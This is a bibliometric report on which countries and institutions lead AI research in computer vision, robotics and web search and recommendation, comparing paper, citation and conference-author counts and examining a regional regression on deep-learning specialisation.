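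China stands out in some computer vision tasks. It produced 56 percent of the papers on person re-identification from 2015 to 2019, and almost two thirds of those published in 2019. But researchers worldwide published fewer than 600 papers on the task that year, less than 1 percent of vision research.

Surveillance could still have influenced vision research indirectly. About half of the vision papers from 2019 named general tasks such as object detection, which can help a camera find a suspect or a car avoid a cyclist. If a surveillance company funded a laboratory that published only on such tasks, the laboratory's papers would not count as surveillance research. Nobody has measured how much research is funded this way.

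The timing suggests that commercial demand did not create the speciality. According to CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision*, Chinese patenting in vision began to grow in 2007 and rose steeply only from 2016, years after the research speciality appeared. Vision's share of Chinese AI research also did not grow between 2015 and 2019, when patents were multiplying. Demand may have helped sustain the speciality and created jobs for its graduates.

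Large collections of images may also have given Chinese researchers an advantage, but this is conjecture. China's high share of person re-identification papers fits this explanation, since that work needs footage of people from several cameras, but it fits the surveillance explanation equally well. There is weak evidence against a general advantage in data from medicine, where hospitals hold enormous numbers of scans, yet China has only 15 percent of the papers on AI in medicine, compared with 21 percent for the United States, in ETO's count. The evidence is weak because that category also includes much work that does not use images.

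The Strategist attributes China's lead to long-term state investment in research. But China now leads in 69 of ASPI's 74 technologies, which suggests broad spending more than a preference for vision. Zhou and colleagues leave the effects of funding and industrial policy to future work. Testing whether funding explains the speciality in vision would require comparing grants for vision with grants for other subfields before the speciality appeared.

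Shared benchmarks, which are public sets of test problems on which anyone can compare results, may have made computer vision attractive to new research groups. Market-1501, for example, is a person re-identification benchmark with images from six cameras at a supermarket. Scores on it improved greatly between 2014 and 2019, then levelled off at about 95 percent. The most cited re-identification paper of 2019, by researchers at leading Chinese institutions, owed its high score mainly to general improvements in training neural networks. A new group with a few good graphics processors could do this kind of work and show its value through benchmark scores before establishing a reputation.

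This would help explain why countries with fast-growing research systems publish heavily on vision, and the Almanac's figures partly fit. Among the ten countries with the most AI papers, AI research grew fastest in India, China and South Korea from 2019 to 2024, and these three also devote the largest shares of it to vision. Italy is an exception. Its AI output grew by 70 percent, the fourth-fastest rate, but vision makes up less than 26 percent of it. Ten countries are too few to establish a cause, and language research also has public benchmarks.

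## Robotics

In 2005, Japan was the centre of robotics research. Paper Copilot's *IROS 2005 Venue Overview* lists 701 authors in Japan, 382 in the United States and 194 each in China and South Korea at the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), one of the field's two main conferences. The University of Tokyo had the most authors, and the next three institutions were also Japanese. At the other main conference, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), Carnegie Mellon came first that year and the University of Tokyo second, according to Paper Copilot's *ICRA 2005 Venue Overview*. The 2013 IEEE study similarly found robotics concentrated in Japan and the north-eastern United States. Carnegie Mellon has since kept its position, but Japan has fallen well behind China and the United States.

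### Authors at the main conferences

China had the most authors at IROS 2024, with 2,024, followed by the United States with 1,576, Germany with 571 and Japan with 433, according to Paper Copilot's *IROS 2024 Venue Overview*. Japan had far fewer authors than in 2005, even though the conference accepted more than twice as many papers. The Robotics Society of Japan co-sponsors IROS (Han, Guo and Wang, 2026, *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration*), which if anything should raise Japan's figure.

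The United States still led at ICRA in 2024, with 2,741 authors to China's 2,438, according to Paper Copilot's *ICRA 2024 Venue Overview*. Japan, which hosted the conference in Yokohama, came fifth with 271, and the University of Tokyo was not among the top eight institutions at either ICRA or IROS that year. Carnegie Mellon and MIT were the top two institutions at ICRA. Carnegie Mellon also had the most authors at the much smaller RSS conference in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *RSS 2025 Venue Overview*.

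The United States had nearly as many authors as China at the two main robotics conferences combined (4,317 to 4,462). At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, China had 2.2 times as many authors as the United States in the same year.

These counts are rough. Paper Copilot's ICRA and IROS totals for individual authors are all even, so the site probably counts each person's papers twice. Its totals for countries and institutions include odd numbers and do not seem to be double-counted.

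A conference's location may also affect who takes part. The United States had the most participants at ICRA 2025 in Atlanta, according to ICRA. Chinese researchers and companies presented nearly 1,000 papers at IROS 2025 in Hangzhou, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University Global College, whose dean chaired the conference. ICRA 2026 took place in Vienna, outside both countries. PulseAugur's *ICRA 2026*, a page of news summaries, ranks Tsinghua first with 74 papers and places 11 Chinese institutions in the top 20, although this count may include rejected submissions.

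### Papers and citations

ETO's Research Almanac covers far more than two conferences. The table shows its figures for English-language robotics papers from 2019 to 2024. As with vision, highly cited papers are the top 10 percent by citations, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

| Country | Robotics papers | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Citations per paper | Highly cited papers | Highly cited share of its robotics papers |
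|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 64,020 | 86% | 14.7 | 8,390 | 13% |
| United States | 37,957 | 14% | 21.4 | 6,068 | 16% |
| Japan | 16,996 | 1% | 7.5 | 792 | 5% |
| Germany | 12,564 | 17% | 17.6 | 1,609 | 13% |
| India | 11,091 | 80% | 7.6 | under 770 | under 7% |
| United Kingdom | 10,977 | 26% | 23.0 | 2,054 | 19% |
| Italy | 9,678 | 19% | 17.9 | 1,454 | 15% |
| South Korea | 7,608 | 30% | 17.6 | 985 | 13% |

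China has 1.7 times as many robotics papers as the United States, 1.4 times as many highly cited papers and about 1.2 times as many total citations. This lead is modest compared with computer vision, where the same ratios are 3.2, 2.3 and 1.8. It could grow quickly, however, since Chinese robotics output rose by 86 percent over the period and American output by only 14 percent.

Robotics is also less concentrated than vision. The top three countries account for 26, 15 and 7 percent of the world's robotics papers, or 48 percent in total, compared with 59 percent for the top three in vision. The 2013 study found nearly the opposite, as robotics then stood out as the field that a few places dominated.

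Eight of the ten institutions with the most robotics papers are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 3,417. The other two are France's national research centre, the CNRS, and the Technical University of Munich. For highly cited papers, seven of the top ten are Chinese, and the others are MIT (third), ETH Zurich (fifth) and Carnegie Mellon (sixth). No Japanese institution is on either list.

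### ASPI's high-risk rating

ASPI's tracker gives China a much bigger lead than the Almanac does. In the 2026 update, The Strategist reported that "advanced robotics" and "autonomous systems operation" had both moved from a medium to a high risk of Chinese monopoly, based on highly cited papers from 2021 to 2025. A high-risk rating requires a threefold lead and eight of the top ten institutions, while the Almanac's robotics figures show China with a 1.4-fold lead and seven of the top ten.

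Differences in how each team counts joint papers could explain most of a similar but smaller gap in vision, but not the gap in robotics. Reducing the Chinese and American robotics totals by the same percentages as in the vision example raises China's lead only to about 1.8 times.

The choice of database is a more likely cause. ASPI uses Web of Science, which consists mostly of journals and so gives less weight to the ICRA and IROS conferences, where American authors are about as numerous as Chinese ones. ASPI also starts its period two years later and selects papers by keyword, so its "advanced robotics" may be a different set of papers.

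The two sources disagree just as much on autonomy, which in the Almanac includes self-driving vehicles and teams of cooperating machines. ASPI's rating alone would suggest that the United States has already lost this field to China. ETO, however, found that each country had about 26 percent of the highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024, and that the American ones averaged 143 citations and the Chinese ones 120.

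### How much of robotics counts as AI

Because robotics extends well beyond AI, a country's position depends on what analysts count as AI robotics. In July 2021, CSET selected from its clusters of papers that cite one another those in which more than 25 percent of the papers were about robotics and at least 25 percent were about AI. Of the 477 clusters that qualified, CSET classed 419 as computer science and only 37 as engineering.

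The second condition must account for some of that imbalance, because it excludes clusters on purely mechanical topics. CSET gives the example of robotic arms that a person operates by hand, which may not count as AI. It does not report how many robotics clusters failed the AI test, so the share of all robotics that is AI cannot be calculated from the 477. Most of these clusters also contain a substantial amount of other work. Robotics papers made up half or less of the total in 210 clusters and more than three quarters in only 65.

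CSET described four clusters in detail, and each had a different leading country.

| Cluster | Papers | Share about robotics | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots that push and carry loads | 271 | 100% | Japan |
| Test scenarios for automated vehicles | 1,384 | 25% | Germany |
| Tiny grippers and precision assembly | 2,066 | 53% | China |
| Assistive robots for disabled children | 215 | over 72% | Canada |

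The vehicle cluster only just qualified as a robotics cluster. Counting whole clusters would classify all 1,384 of its papers as robotics, although only about 350 are, and Germany would benefit most. Requiring at least half of a cluster's papers to be about robotics would exclude this cluster and remove Germany's advantage. CSET chose two of the four clusters because they had the highest and lowest shares of robotics papers, so the sample is not representative, but it shows that "robotics" contains several fields with different leaders.

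The Almanac labels each paper individually, which avoids the problem of mixed clusters, but rankings still differ between neighbouring topics. India is fifth in robotics but third in autonomy, with 2,051 papers, behind China's 4,355 and the United States' 3,989, according to ETO. Japan is third in robotics but outside the top four in autonomy. Its strengths are probably in the more mechanical parts of the field, and a classifier trained on arXiv's categories may miss some of that work.

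### Laboratories, factories and parts

A robotics group needs machines, a workshop, test space and a supply of parts, as well as computers and data. Some research can be done in simulation, but the *Call for Papers* for CoRL, a robot learning conference, encourages authors to report experiments on real robots. If these requirements matter, robotics should be more common in countries with money for equipment or a robot industry nearby.

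India fits the first part of this prediction. It produces 13 percent of the world's vision papers but only 4 percent of its robotics papers. It does better in autonomy, where more of the work can be done without hardware. India's vision output also grew twice as fast as its robotics output.

The number of industrial robots a country installs is a poor guide to how many robotics papers it publishes. The world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to an International Federation of Robotics figure cited in Accu's *The Countries Leading the Robotic Revolution*. China installed more than half of them, and Japan and the United States each installed less than a tenth. China also has the most robotics papers, but the United States has more than twice as many as Japan without installing more robots.

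It may be a better guide to the share of a country's AI research that goes to robotics. The next table combines the Almanac's robotics counts with its figures for vision and for AI as a whole.

| Country | Robotics share of AI papers | Robotics papers for every 100 AI papers outside vision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19% | 26 |
| South Korea | 16% | 25 |
| China | 14% | 25 |
| United States | 15% | 19 |
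| United Kingdom | 14% | 19 |
| India | 6% | 10 |

Of the six countries compared, Germany and South Korea devote the largest shares of their AI research to robotics, and both have many more robots per factory worker than the United States or the United Kingdom. China's share matches theirs only if its enormous computer vision output is excluded. This suggests that robot use in factories may help explain the focus on robotics research, but six countries is a very small sample, and excluding vision favours that explanation.

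Patents give a similar result. CSET found, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, that China received nearly 35 percent of the world's robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, followed by Japan, South Korea and the United States. The United States ranks higher in papers, where it is second, and it came first in patents for military and aerospace robots. Defence and space programmes may therefore have given American roboticists some of the support that roboticists elsewhere got from manufacturers.

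Japan's robotics research output rose by only 1 percent from 2019 to 2024, despite the country's strong industry. The weakness is not specific to robotics, since Japan has declined in most of science. By Hung's count, its share of all AI papers has fallen by about two thirds since 2000, and The Strategist found it among the top five countries in just three of ASPI's 74 technologies, down from ten a decade ago. Industry may influence which subfields a country's researchers choose, but the size of the whole research system depends on other things.

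Local parts suppliers seem less important than one might expect. *Sunny Cheung Testimony* (Cheung, 2025) reports that China's 2015 industrial plan called for breakthroughs in precision motors, sensors and reducers (the gears that turn a motor's speed into force) because the country relied on foreign ones. Yet China had already tied for third place at IROS ten years earlier. Laboratories can import what they need, and manufacturers are keen to sell to them. *ICRA 2025 was bigger and more serious* (itcanthink) notes that many makers of humanoid robots came to the conference mostly to sell hardware to research groups.

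Chinese policy has favoured robotics for years, and Cheung notes that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made it a priority. Even so, the number of Chinese robotics papers grew by 86 percent, compared with 101 percent for computer vision and more still for AI as a whole. If the plans increased robotics research, they did not increase it enough to raise its share of Chinese AI papers.

Manufacturers publish some robotics research themselves. Honda has the most papers of any company in the Almanac, with 288, and the top ten also includes Bosch, Toyota and Chinese makers of weapons, aircraft and electronics. But the ten together account for less than 1 percent of the world's robotics papers. Any large effect industry has on where robotics research is done must therefore come through universities, for example through grants, joint projects and the promise of jobs for graduates.

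### Robotics at a machine-learning conference

According to ETO's Almanac, robotics grew by 54 percent from 2017 to 2022, while AI as a whole grew by 121 percent. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. It covers all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and finds that "Reinforcement Learning and Robotics" was both the largest field and the fastest-growing one. It also finds that China had become the largest contributor to the conference and was growing fastest.

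The category combines robotics with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Roboticists use reinforcement learning to teach machines to walk and grasp, but other researchers use it to train programs that play games or large language models that solve mathematical problems. Praas and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two fields, so the growth could have come largely from language models. Even within robot learning, only some research uses reinforcement learning. At CoRL in 2025, 30 of the 263 papers had "reinforcement learning" as a keyword and 33 had "imitation learning", in which a robot copies demonstrations, according to Paper Copilot's *CORL 2025 Venue Overview*. Some authors will have used other keywords for the same methods, since the site lists "manipulation", "robot manipulation" and "robotic manipulation" separately.

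Papers at a machine-learning conference can show whether machine-learning researchers are becoming interested in robots, and which countries those researchers work in. They provide very little information about people who design robot hands, motors and control systems, because those people publish elsewhere. A country could also double its robotics presence at NeurIPS without buying any robots if its researchers worked in simulation.

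The interest is probably real, because robotics conferences have also moved towards machine learning. PulseAugur describes vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce movements, as a dominant theme at ICRA 2026. Building these models requires skills from vision and language research. If they spread, countries that are strong in those subfields should find it easier to enter robotics, and robotics research may become concentrated in more of the same places as vision research.

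### Why citations favour some countries

Robotics papers attract fewer citations than vision papers, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found about robotics topics. In the Almanac, American robotics papers average less than half as many citations as American vision papers, and Chinese robotics papers average about three fifths as many as Chinese vision papers. One plausible reason is that anyone can download a vision model and build on it right away, whereas a new robot hand is useful mainly to groups that can afford to make one. Because of this citation gap, a university that replaced its vision groups with equally good robotics groups would fall in any citation-based ranking of AI.

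This puts countries that concentrate on robotics at a disadvantage in rankings of AI as a whole, but it cannot explain Japan's position within robotics. Only 5 percent of Japan's robotics papers are among the top 10 percent in the field, so the country drops from third place to eighth when only highly cited papers are counted. Japanese groups may work on less cited topics within robotics, such as manufacturing. Some of their papers may also be in Japanese with only an English abstract, so the Almanac includes them but most foreigners can't read them. Papers from well-known Japanese companies are cited more often, with averages of 18.5 citations for Honda and 15.3 for Toyota, at least twice the national figure of 7.5.

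Switzerland is not among the ten countries with the most robotics papers, but it has 788 highly cited ones, almost as many as Japan. These average 101 citations each, more than those of any other country in the top ten for highly cited papers. ETH Zurich contributed to 439 of them. One very good university can make a small country influential in robotics, but the country's position then depends on a few laboratories.

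Paper and citation counts miss work that companies keep private. ETO warns that much military and commercial research never becomes public, and this may matter more in robotics than in vision because so many robotics results are products. Writing about ICRA 2025, itcanthink remarked that Figure and Tesla, two American companies developing humanoid robots, never appear in the conference's lists. Publication counts will miss most of what such companies know, whatever country they are in.

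## Data mining, web search and recommendation

Researchers who would have called their work data mining in 2010 may now call it data science, machine learning, recommendation or information retrieval. Good recent figures by country exist for some of these areas but not for data mining itself, so any account of where data miners work today is partly inferred from neighbouring fields.

### What became of data mining

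Around 2010, data mining had close ties to databases. An older ranking in Fournier-Viger's *the top journals and conferences in data mining data science* lists four conferences at the top of the field: KDD, ICDE (data engineering), CIKM (information and knowledge management) and ICDM. ICDE had 4,012 publications and KDD had 2,063, so a country with many database researchers would have looked strong in data mining. The ranking also included workshops on mining web and network data.

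Most of these topics now belong to other fields. CSRankings has a separate database category. SIGIR, the main society for information retrieval, includes both CIKM and WSDM, a conference on "search and data mining on the Web", in its *Sponsored Conferences*. Some topics also grew into fields with their own names. Early data miners looked for products that people buy together, and a program that uses such patterns to suggest a shopper's next purchase is now called a recommender system.

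KDD's organisers have also changed how they describe the conference. They presented the 2024 meeting as "the premier Data Science conference", according to APICe's *30th ACM SIGKDD Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*. KDD's *Research Track*, the call for papers for 2026, expands "Data Science" to "Data Science and AI".

An analyst who searched for the phrase "data mining" would therefore miss much of the recent work. At the 2025 Web Conference, which covers search, recommendation and online networks, the leading keywords were variants of "large language model", with 38 uses, and "graph neural network", with 16, according to Paper Copilot's *WWW 2025 Venue Overview*. (A graph neural network learns from linked data, such as shoppers and the products they bought.) "Data mining" was not among the top eight. Use of the newer terms also changed within a year. In 2024, graph neural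 networks came first with 37 uses and language models had 23, according to Paper Copilot's *WWW 2024 Venue Overview*.

Conference lists classify KDD differently. Paper Copilot puts it under "Data Mining & Analysis" but puts the Web Conference and SIGIR, the main retrieval conference, under "Databases & Information Systems". CSRankings lists KDD's society under machine learning, but Fournier-Viger complained in a piece titled *CSRankings* that the site had removed the conference itself, effectively eliminating data mining from the ranking. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* still marks KDD as a CSRankings conference.

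Removing KDD from the count of machine learning papers can change which country appears to lead. Suppose one country has 300 papers at the main machine learning conferences and 100 at KDD, and another has 350 and 20. The first leads by 400 to 370 with KDD included, and the second leads by 350 to 300 without it. If a data series stopped counting KDD partway through, the second country would appear to overtake the first even if neither had changed its output.

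Leaving out KDD removes the field's main conference from an analysis of data mining, though it has little effect on totals for AI as a whole. KDD accepted 174 research papers in 2019 and 313 in 2023, according to its chairs' slides, KDD (2023). A forum post in *KDD 2025 2nd-round Review Results* gives 411 for 2024, plus 151 papers in a separate track on applied data science. Together these make 562 papers, nearly as many as the Web Conference and SIGIR combined in a typical recent year. Chen and colleagues counted about 21,400 AI papers in CSRankings data for 2024, and adding KDD's 562 would raise that total by less than 3 percent.

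### Where the research is done

The most useful recent figures are Paper Copilot's counts of authors at the Web Conference.

| Country | Authors, 2024 | Authors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,025 | 1,217 |
| United States | 394 | 329 |
| Australia | 84 | 144 |
| Singapore | 65 | 56 |
| South Korea | 43 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 27 |
| Germany | 22 | 27 |
| Canada | 13 | 22 |

China had 2.6 times as many authors as the United States in 2024 and 3.7 times as many in 2025. The conference accepted almost the same number of papers in both years (405 and 409), so Chinese researchers' share of it grew. China's lead was smaller at CVPR in both years, and the two countries were nearly level at the two main robotics conferences in 2024. Location probably explains some of the smaller changes in the table. The 2025 meeting was in Sydney, which may be why the number of Australian authors rose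 by 60.

China had 66 percent of the authors from the eight countries in 2025. Its share of all authors must be lower, but is uncertain because Paper Copilot gives no world total. *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs* (Yom-Tov, 2025) reports a median of six authors per accepted paper, which implies about 2,450 authors in total and a Chinese share of about half.

Even half is well above China's share of all AI papers, which Hung puts at 36 percent in 2025, compared with 46 percent for the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India combined. At the Web Conference that year, the seven other countries in the table had 641 authors in total, about half as many as China. India, one of the largest producers of AI papers, had at most 22.

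The eight institutions with the most authors in 2025 were all in mainland China or Hong Kong, led by Zhejiang University with 87 and Tsinghua with 64. Together, the eight account for only about a third of the Chinese total, so the work is spread over many institutions, as in vision. Renmin University of China ranked fourth in both years, although it is not among the top five for vision papers. No company was in the top eight in either year.

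The evidence for KDD is much poorer. Paper Copilot's *KDD 2025 Venue Overview* has no data on countries or institutions. *Predicting the future relevance of research institutions* (2016), which won a contest to forecast which institutions would do best at several conferences, found that an institution's average number of KDD papers from 2011 to 2015 seemed to predict its future results well. This suggests that the leading institutions changed little from year to year. China's present lead in data mining is therefore inferred from the Web Conference. The inference is reasonable because the two conferences' topics overlap so much, but the size of the lead at KDD could be quite different.

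ASPI's category of "advanced data analytics" does not fill the gap because its data come mostly from journals, while KDD, SIGIR and the Web Conference are conferences. China's high monopoly-risk rating in that category is consistent with the Web Conference figures, but the two sources could cover largely different papers.

Recommendation research has a different geography at RecSys, its specialist conference. *Behind Recommender Systems* (Porcaro, Vinagre and colleagues, 2023) traced the countries of RecSys authors from 2007 to 2022. The United States had the most authors, and nine countries supplied between 65 and 85 percent of authors each year. Six of the nine were European, including Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. A group of 139 developing countries that included China never supplied more than about 20 percent.

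A single RecSys meeting is a poor guide to who leads, though. The American share rose from 21 percent (about 56 people) in 2013, when the conference was in Hong Kong, to 44 percent (about 103 people) the next year in Silicon Valley. The share stayed below 44 percent when RecSys met in five other American cities during the period, so local companies may have contributed to the rise, as well as shorter journeys.

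Much of the most influential work on recommendation appeared outside RecSys. Of the five most cited web and retrieval papers in the five-subfield study by Li, Jin and colleagues, three are about recommendation, and their first authors were in Singapore and China. An analyst who counted only RecSys papers would miss these three and find the United States and Europe leading the field.

Retrieval counts can also miss work outside computer science. Schaer, Myshkina and Keller (2023), in *Preliminary Results of a Scientometric Analysis of the German Information Retrieval Community*, note that Germany's retrieval researchers are split between information science and computer science. Earlier studies covered only the information scientists, while the six conferences in their own study lean towards computer science. Germany's low position in the table may partly reflect this split.

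### Collaboration in web and retrieval research

In the five-subfield study, China accounted for about 30 percent of participation in international collaboration in web and retrieval research from 2020 to 2024, almost the same as its 29.8 percent share across all five subfields. Li, Jin and colleagues call the web and retrieval figure a clear advantage. If China led in this subfield, the United States must have had a smaller share than China's, compared with 34.6 percent across all five.

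These shares cover only papers with authors in more than one country, which made up 38 percent of the field's papers in those years. They exclude a paper written entirely in Beijing, for example, so China's share of total output could easily be larger, as it is at the Web Conference.

Work between Chinese and American researchers made up about 15 percent of international collaboration in this field, compared with 12.4 percent across the five subfields and about 8 percent in machine learning. If China's 30 percent share is measured against the same total, about half of its international collaboration in the field was with the United States.

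Author groups in web and retrieval research also appear more tightly knit. Li, Jin and colleagues calculated a clustering coefficient for the 1,000 most productive authors in each field, which measures how often an author's collaborators have also worked with one another. It is 0 if none of them have and 1 if all of them have. Each pair of collaborators is weighted by the square root of the product of the numbers of papers the author wrote with each of them, so frequent collaborators count for more.

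For example, an author has written nine papers with Ana, four with Ben and one with Carla. The pair of Ana and Ben has a weight of √(9 × 4) = 6, Ana and Carla 3, and Ben and Carla 2, for a total of 11. If Ana and Ben are the only pair who have worked together, the coefficient is 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. Without weights it would be 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

From 2020 to 2024, the average coefficient was 0.551 in web and retrieval research, compared with 0.399 in language, 0.377 in machine learning, 0.340 in vision and 0.324 in general AI. Li, Jin and colleagues suggest that web researchers work on closely related tasks and that demand from industry is concentrated.

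Part of the difference may come from how the coefficient is calculated. Everyone on a joint paper is linked to everyone else, so larger teams raise the coefficient, and web papers had the most authors on average (5.1, compared with 4.5 in general AI). The size of the field probably matters more. If web research has only 7,280 papers, as seems likely once the study's swapped totals are corrected, its top 1,000 authors must include many people with few papers, who often have only one group of collaborators, all linked to one another. The coefficient also fell in every field as the field grew, which fits this explanation.

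The groups do not seem to have lasted especially long. Li, Jin and colleagues measured how much each author's set of collaborators overlapped from one five-year period to the next, dividing the number of collaborators common to both periods by the total number in either. An author with ten collaborators in each period who kept only one of them would score 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.05. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the overlap rose to between 0.05 and 0.08 in the other four fields but did not rise in web and retrieval research. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless describe collaboration in the field as highly stable.

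### Access to user records

Search engines, shops and delivery services record what millions of people look for, click on and buy. Researchers can use these records to train recommender systems, and the companies can test the systems on real customers. If outsiders cannot get the same access, research may concentrate at these companies and the universities that work with them.

SIGWEB's *WWW '24* (2024) includes work from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site whose search engine had trouble with rare queries because shoppers' words did not match the product descriptions. The researchers had a language model propose several rewrites of each query, used Taobao's own system to rank them, and trained the model on the rankings. They then ran an A/B test, in which some customers got the new version and others the old one. The new version increased sales, and Taobao adopted it in October 2023. A university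 group could have built a similar model, but would have needed a partner at Taobao to run that test.

Some university researchers get access by working with a company. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company, described five of its KDD 2024 papers, on topics such as advertising and pooling delivery orders. It wrote one with researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the five-subfield study, Alibaba, which owns Taobao, was the most frequent company collaborator in web and retrieval research, with 437 collaborations.

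Patterns of joint work over a longer period also give some support to the idea that academics who study recommendation need companies' records. In *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) sorted papers by whether their authors worked at universities, companies or both. RecSys was among the ten most common conferences only for papers that combined the two. But only about 15 percent of all the papers had a company author.

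Influential work does not require private records, either. All five of the most cited web and retrieval papers had first authors at universities in Asia. One, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a study of Twitter, a Californian company. Researchers can also compare recommendation methods on public datasets, such as the film ratings in MovieLens.

Access to records only partly explains national differences. The United States and China have the largest internet companies and the most authors at the Web Conference. But access alone cannot explain why China had 3.7 times as many authors as the United States, since both countries have such companies. Australia came third in both years without a comparable internet company, and South Korea, which has its own large search company, Naver, came fifth. Access probably has more influence on which groups within a country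 can do applied work, and with whom, than on how much the country publishes.

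## Local industry and the case of California

Companies have user records, practical problems to solve, large computing clusters, and money for grants and salaries, all of which might attract AI researchers. They also hire graduates, and some of their staff work at universities too. If these advantages are easier to use from nearby, a region's companies should influence how much AI research its universities do and in which subfields.

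### How companies and research attract each other

Distance matters more for some of these advantages than for others. A company can send a dataset or lend computing time to a laboratory on another continent, but a researcher who divides the week between a company and a university has to live near both. Private data may also matter less than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers that used no open dataset fell from 32 percent in 2014 to 9 percent in 2024. None of the five conferences specialises in web search or recommendation, where private records probably still matter more.

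High salaries could reduce the number of papers from nearby universities. The top 1 percent of AI scientists in the private sector earn about $2 million a year, according to a gentic.news report on the research, *Study of 42,000 AI Researchers Shows Industry Salaries Top $2M*. Those who moved from universities to technology companies published far fewer papers and filed 530 percent more patents. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight into industry. A large company could therefore make a region better at AI while making its universities look weaker on a map of papers.

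Universities also give rise to companies. Google grew out of a doctoral project at Stanford and later supported research with the university. Li, Jin and colleagues mention that Stanford researchers and Google engineers worked together on the company's early search algorithm, and they describe Google Brain, a deep-learning project, as a joint initiative of Google and Stanford.

There is some evidence for this reverse path. Micol et al. (2026) studied deep-tech start-ups, young companies built on new science or engineering, in 272 European regions. They found that local knowledge and talent in the relevant technologies mattered more to whether these companies emerged than the general quality of the business environment did.

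A region with strong universities and strong companies could have followed either path. To tell which, an analyst needs to know at least whether the universities or the companies came first. The deep-learning geography study tried to establish the order by using companies and research from before 2012 to predict where deep learning flourished afterwards.

### Matching papers with companies

Klinger and colleagues chose to study deep learning because they considered it a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, like electricity. They expected such a technology to develop faster where its inventors and users are close together, because inventors can then learn what industries need and companies can learn what the technology can do.

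The researchers started with the same set of about 134,000 arXiv papers that they used to compare categories. Because arXiv's records of authors and affiliations can be incomplete, they looked up each title in Microsoft Academic Graph and found a match for 90 percent. They then matched the institutions' names to a registry that gives coordinates, and used a boundary map to assign each institution to a region. This produced about 240,000 paper-institution pairs.

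The team identified deep-learning papers with a program that sorts words from the abstracts into topics. Two of its 28 topics were about deep learning and included terms such as "convolutional neural networks". The team classed a paper as deep learning if it contained enough of the words in either topic, and 15,062 papers (11 percent) did.

The company data came from Crunchbase, a commercial directory of technology businesses. It gave the location, founding year, sector and a short description of 257,000 organisations. The team trained a program to predict a company's sector from its description, then ran it on the abstracts of the arXiv papers. They counted a paper as related to a sector if the program assigned that sector a probability of at least 99 percent.

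Most of the links make sense. The program linked robotics papers to science and engineering companies, and papers on sound to music and audio companies. But it also linked game theory, a branch of mathematics, to the gaming industry, probably because they share vocabulary.

The team used these links to score each region on two measures. "Related research" is the region's specialisation in each arXiv subject, weighted by how often that subject appears together with deep learning. "Related industry" is its specialisation in each Crunchbase sector, weighted by how closely the sector matches deep-learning papers. The analysis covers 451 regions, the top quarter by number of arXiv papers.

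### The regression, term by term

The quantity to be explained is a region's specialisation index in deep learning after 2012. The equation is:

later specialisation = b₀ + b₁ × earlier specialisation + b₂ × related research + b₃ × related industry + b₄ × (related research × related industry) + b₅ × (related research × all companies) + b₆ × all research + b₇ × China + error

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
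|---|---|---|
| Specialisation in deep learning before 2012 | 0.126 | 0.043 |
| Related research | 0.006 | 0.084 |
| Related industry | −0.135 | 0.090 |
| Related research × related industry | 0.229 | 0.111 |
| Related research × all companies | 0.207 | 0.080 |
| All arXiv research | −0.083 | 0.081 |
| Region is in China | 1.586 | 0.212 |

The China term is 1 for Chinese regions and 0 for others. The remaining terms are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely regions differ. The first coefficient indicates mild path dependence. If the other terms were equal, a region one standard deviation more specialised before 2012 was 0.126 standard deviations more specialised afterwards.

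The main result is that regions that combined related research with related industry later specialised more in deep learning, as did regions that combined related research with many companies of any kind. The coefficient on the product of related research and related industry is only about twice its standard error, so it is barely statistically significant.

Neither related research nor related industry has a clear effect of its own in this equation. Because the equation includes a product term, the coefficient on related research applies only to a region with no related industry, which is an unusual case, so the result does not show that research is useless without industry. In a simpler version without the industry terms, related research had a coefficient of 0.155 and a standard error of 0.044, which is strong evidence of a link.

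A 2019 version of the study makes it possible to work out what happens in a more typical region. There Klinger and colleagues report slightly different coefficients (−0.010 for related research, −0.154 for related industry and 0.245 for their product) as well as the correlations between terms. On average, the product rises by 0.64 standard deviations when related research rises by one, and by 0.63 when related industry does. The total effects are therefore roughly:

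- one standard deviation more related research: −0.010 + 0.64 × 0.245 = 0.15
- one standard deviation more related industry: −0.154 + 0.63 × 0.245 = 0.00

More related industry was associated with more specialisation only in regions where related research was above average. It made no difference where related research was average, and was associated with less specialisation where research was weak. This fits the idea that companies need capable researchers nearby to work with, but it also suggests that a region that lacks related research is unlikely to become more specialised by attracting AI companies.

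The second product term is harder to interpret. In the 2019 version, its correlation with the region's total research is 0.84, but its correlation with related research, which is supposed to be one of its two factors, is −0.05. It therefore seems to measure mostly the size of a region's research and technology sectors. In the 2018 version, adding it also changed the coefficient on total research from 0.092 to −0.083, which often happens when two terms contain nearly the same information.

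The whole equation explains only 16.5% of the variation between regions (an R-squared of 0.165). Without the industry terms it explains 14.7%, so local industry adds less than two percentage points. Most of the rest comes from whether a region is in China. Being in China has a correlation of 0.34 with later specialisation, which by itself corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.12 (0.34 × 0.34).

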